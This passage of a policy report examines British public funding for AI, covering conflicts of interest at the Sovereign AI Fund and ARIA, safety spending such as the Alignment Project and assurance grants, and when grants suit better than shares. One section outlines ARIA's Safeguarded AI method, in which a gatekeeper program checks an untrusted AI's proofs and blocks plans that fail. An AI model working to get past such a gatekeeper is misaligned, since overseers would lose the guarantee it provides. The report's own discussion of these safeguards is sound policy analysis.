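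The fund already attaches some conditions. Companies that receive investment or computing time go through due diligence and must obey the law, including British copyright law. A peer in the House of Lords pressed ministers on whether the fund would support companies that train on copyrighted work abroad without a licence. Requiring safety tests would add a similar condition, though it might put off the companies with the most investment offers.

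### Who stands to profit

People who know how to invest in AI start-ups have usually done it before, and may still profit from their earlier investments. Suzanne Ashman became managing partner of the Sovereign AI Fund in May 2026 after a decade as a venture investor, most recently as a general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude (Sovereign AI, 2026). Both funds had backed CuspAI and OLIX since 2024, and the Sovereign AI Fund invested in the same two companies within three months of her appointment.

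Williamson (2026), in *Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, who runs Britain’s Sovereign AI fund, stands to profit*, drew on disclosures that officials attached to an email by mistake. Ashman has carried interest in 17 investment vehicles set up by LocalGlobe and Latitude, three of which relate to CuspAI and OLIX. Ashman also holds a direct personal investment in a third company the fund has backed.

Carried interest is the share of a fund's profits that goes to its managers. Suppose a private fund pays £5 million for a stake in a start-up and later sells it for £55 million. The managers might keep a fifth of the £50 million profit, or £10 million, and a partner entitled to a tenth of that would receive £1 million, even if they had since left the fund. Anything that raises the start-up's value, including state support, increases the payment.

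Narayan had answered the general question for the government in May, when he told Parliament that the managing partner steps aside from decisions that raise any real or perceived conflict, and that the department's most senior official had agreed to the arrangements. He also said that ministers had no part in the appointment, which followed a competition with over 60 candidates. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) contains the same assurances. These remain the strongest official statements on how the fund handles conflicts of interest. Ashman's interests do not show that she took part in the decisions on those companies.

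The assurances still leave out a lot. Neither statement lists the interests, so until December the public could not tell which investments they affected. Neither names the person who chairs the committee when Ashman steps aside. Colleagues who report to the managing partner might also find it awkward to reject a company their boss once backed. And stepping aside works only for decisions about particular companies. A managing partner with an interest in a chip company can sit out the decision on that company's proposal but still join a discussion of how much the fund should spend on chips.

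The fund could fix much of this by publishing the relevant interests with each investment and having someone from outside its staff chair those decisions. In-Q-Tel has a similar problem with its trustees, but it can at least argue that some of its work is secret.

Grant-making bodies have these conflicts too. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, when he accepted a job at Anthropic. The chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest. According to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026), officials had agreed in August that Clifford could stay if he avoided decisions that might benefit Anthropic. He resigned on 6 September, four days after the job became public, but agreed to remain until 6 November. ARIA could not form any partnership with Anthropic during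 that time.

### Public money without shares

Most British spending on AI safety does not buy shares, so looking only at the fund would be misleading. The October plans included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and £165 million for protection against biological threats, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect them. Another £130 million went to defending computer systems with AI. Together these come to £415 million, roughly three times the fund's increase. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the whole package for AI safety and British technology companies at over £700 million.

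Three smaller programmes pay outside researchers and companies.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million, is the most ambitious. It aims to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Experts write a mathematical model of some system, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen to it.
2. An AI system proposes a plan for running the grid, together with a proof that the plan meets the specification.
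3. A separate program, the "gatekeeper", checks the proof and blocks any plan that fails.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid, but it doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system works internally. ARIA had planned to give one organisation £18 million for the machine-learning part of this work. It dropped that plan in 2025 as general-purpose AI models improved, and focused on mathematical tools that such models could use. Nobody has yet shown the whole method controlling an important real-world system.

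A grant-maker can change course like this much more easily than a shareholder can. If ARIA had bought shares in a company founded to do the machine-learning work, it would have had to choose between continuing with an outdated plan and writing off its investment.

The AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million to fund research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The project offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and computing time. By February 2026 its budget had grown to £27 million, and it had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Some of the money comes from AI developers, including OpenAI, which makes the project less independent than a purely public one. The project is too new to have produced many results.

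One recipient shows how small the field is. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a project at the non-profit LawZero that has a grant from the programme, and he also joined its advisory board. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, accepts that each of Bengio's public roles may be properly governed on its own, but asks who checks how they interact.

The AI Assurance Innovation Fund, announced in September 2025 with £11 million, is the closest of the three to the market. Assurance means checking an AI system and giving others evidence that it works as its maker claims. The government wants new assurance methods because many companies sell these checks without agreed standards for their quality.

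Together these programmes have about £97 million, less than a sixth of the Sovereign AI Fund's budget.

### Choosing between a grant and a share

Whether safety research suits investment or grants depends mostly on whether anyone could own and sell the result. A new way to train honest models is most useful if every developer adopts it, so its inventors should publish it, which leaves shareholders nothing to own. The same is true of a list of ways interpretability methods fail. Both suit grants from the Alignment Project. The mathematical tools in Safeguarded AI also suit grants for now, though a company might later charge for applying them to power grids or telephone networks, much as companies charge for supporting free software.

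Assurance tools for banks and hospitals are a better match for the Sovereign AI Fund. These customers have money and must satisfy regulators, and the same software can serve thousands of them. The fund could reasonably start there when investing in its fifth priority sector. It would have to check whether customers want a tool that finds problems or one that produces a reassuring certificate, which may be easier to sell.

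Secure chips need more money than a grant usually provides, and buying shares in the companies that make them does not by itself create a market. The December purchase from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai is a useful precedent because the government promised to be the customer. Earlier, Digital Security by Design paid for a prototype of a safer processor and then waited for customers. The government could make a similar promise for chips with strong verification features, and pay only if independent attackers failed to defeat those features.

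Offering computing time in exchange for a right of first refusal could also work for research that may not become a product. A team could study a new interpretability method on a public supercomputer and publish what it learned. If the team then founded a company, the fund could invest before anyone else, and if the work had no commercial result, the computing time would have been a grant from the state. Nearly everything needed for this already exists. The compute scheme included trust and assurance among its listed subjects, but the first six recipients were working on other things.

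The fund's evaluators should decide soon what they will measure. In a second written answer, Narayan promised robust monitoring and evaluation against the fund's strategic objectives, but the fund could do very well against those objectives without ever investing in a safety company. At little cost, the fund could keep records of the companies it rejects and ask every applicant what it would do without public money. This would give evaluators some evidence of additionality later.

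### State shareholders elsewhere

Other governments have also become shareholders in AI or the industries it depends on, mainly for economic and strategic reasons. The United States took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, paying mostly with money Intel was already due to receive as grants, and in 2026 the American discussion extended to stakes in AI companies. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025 to strengthen its industry. The European Union's InvestAI plan aims to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres, and the European Commission has planned a separate fund to help technology companies grow without moving abroad. European officials talk about trustworthy AI more than the others do, but they rely mainly on regulation to get it. Britain's fund does list safety as one of its sectors, and Britain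 could become the first of these governments to invest in it.
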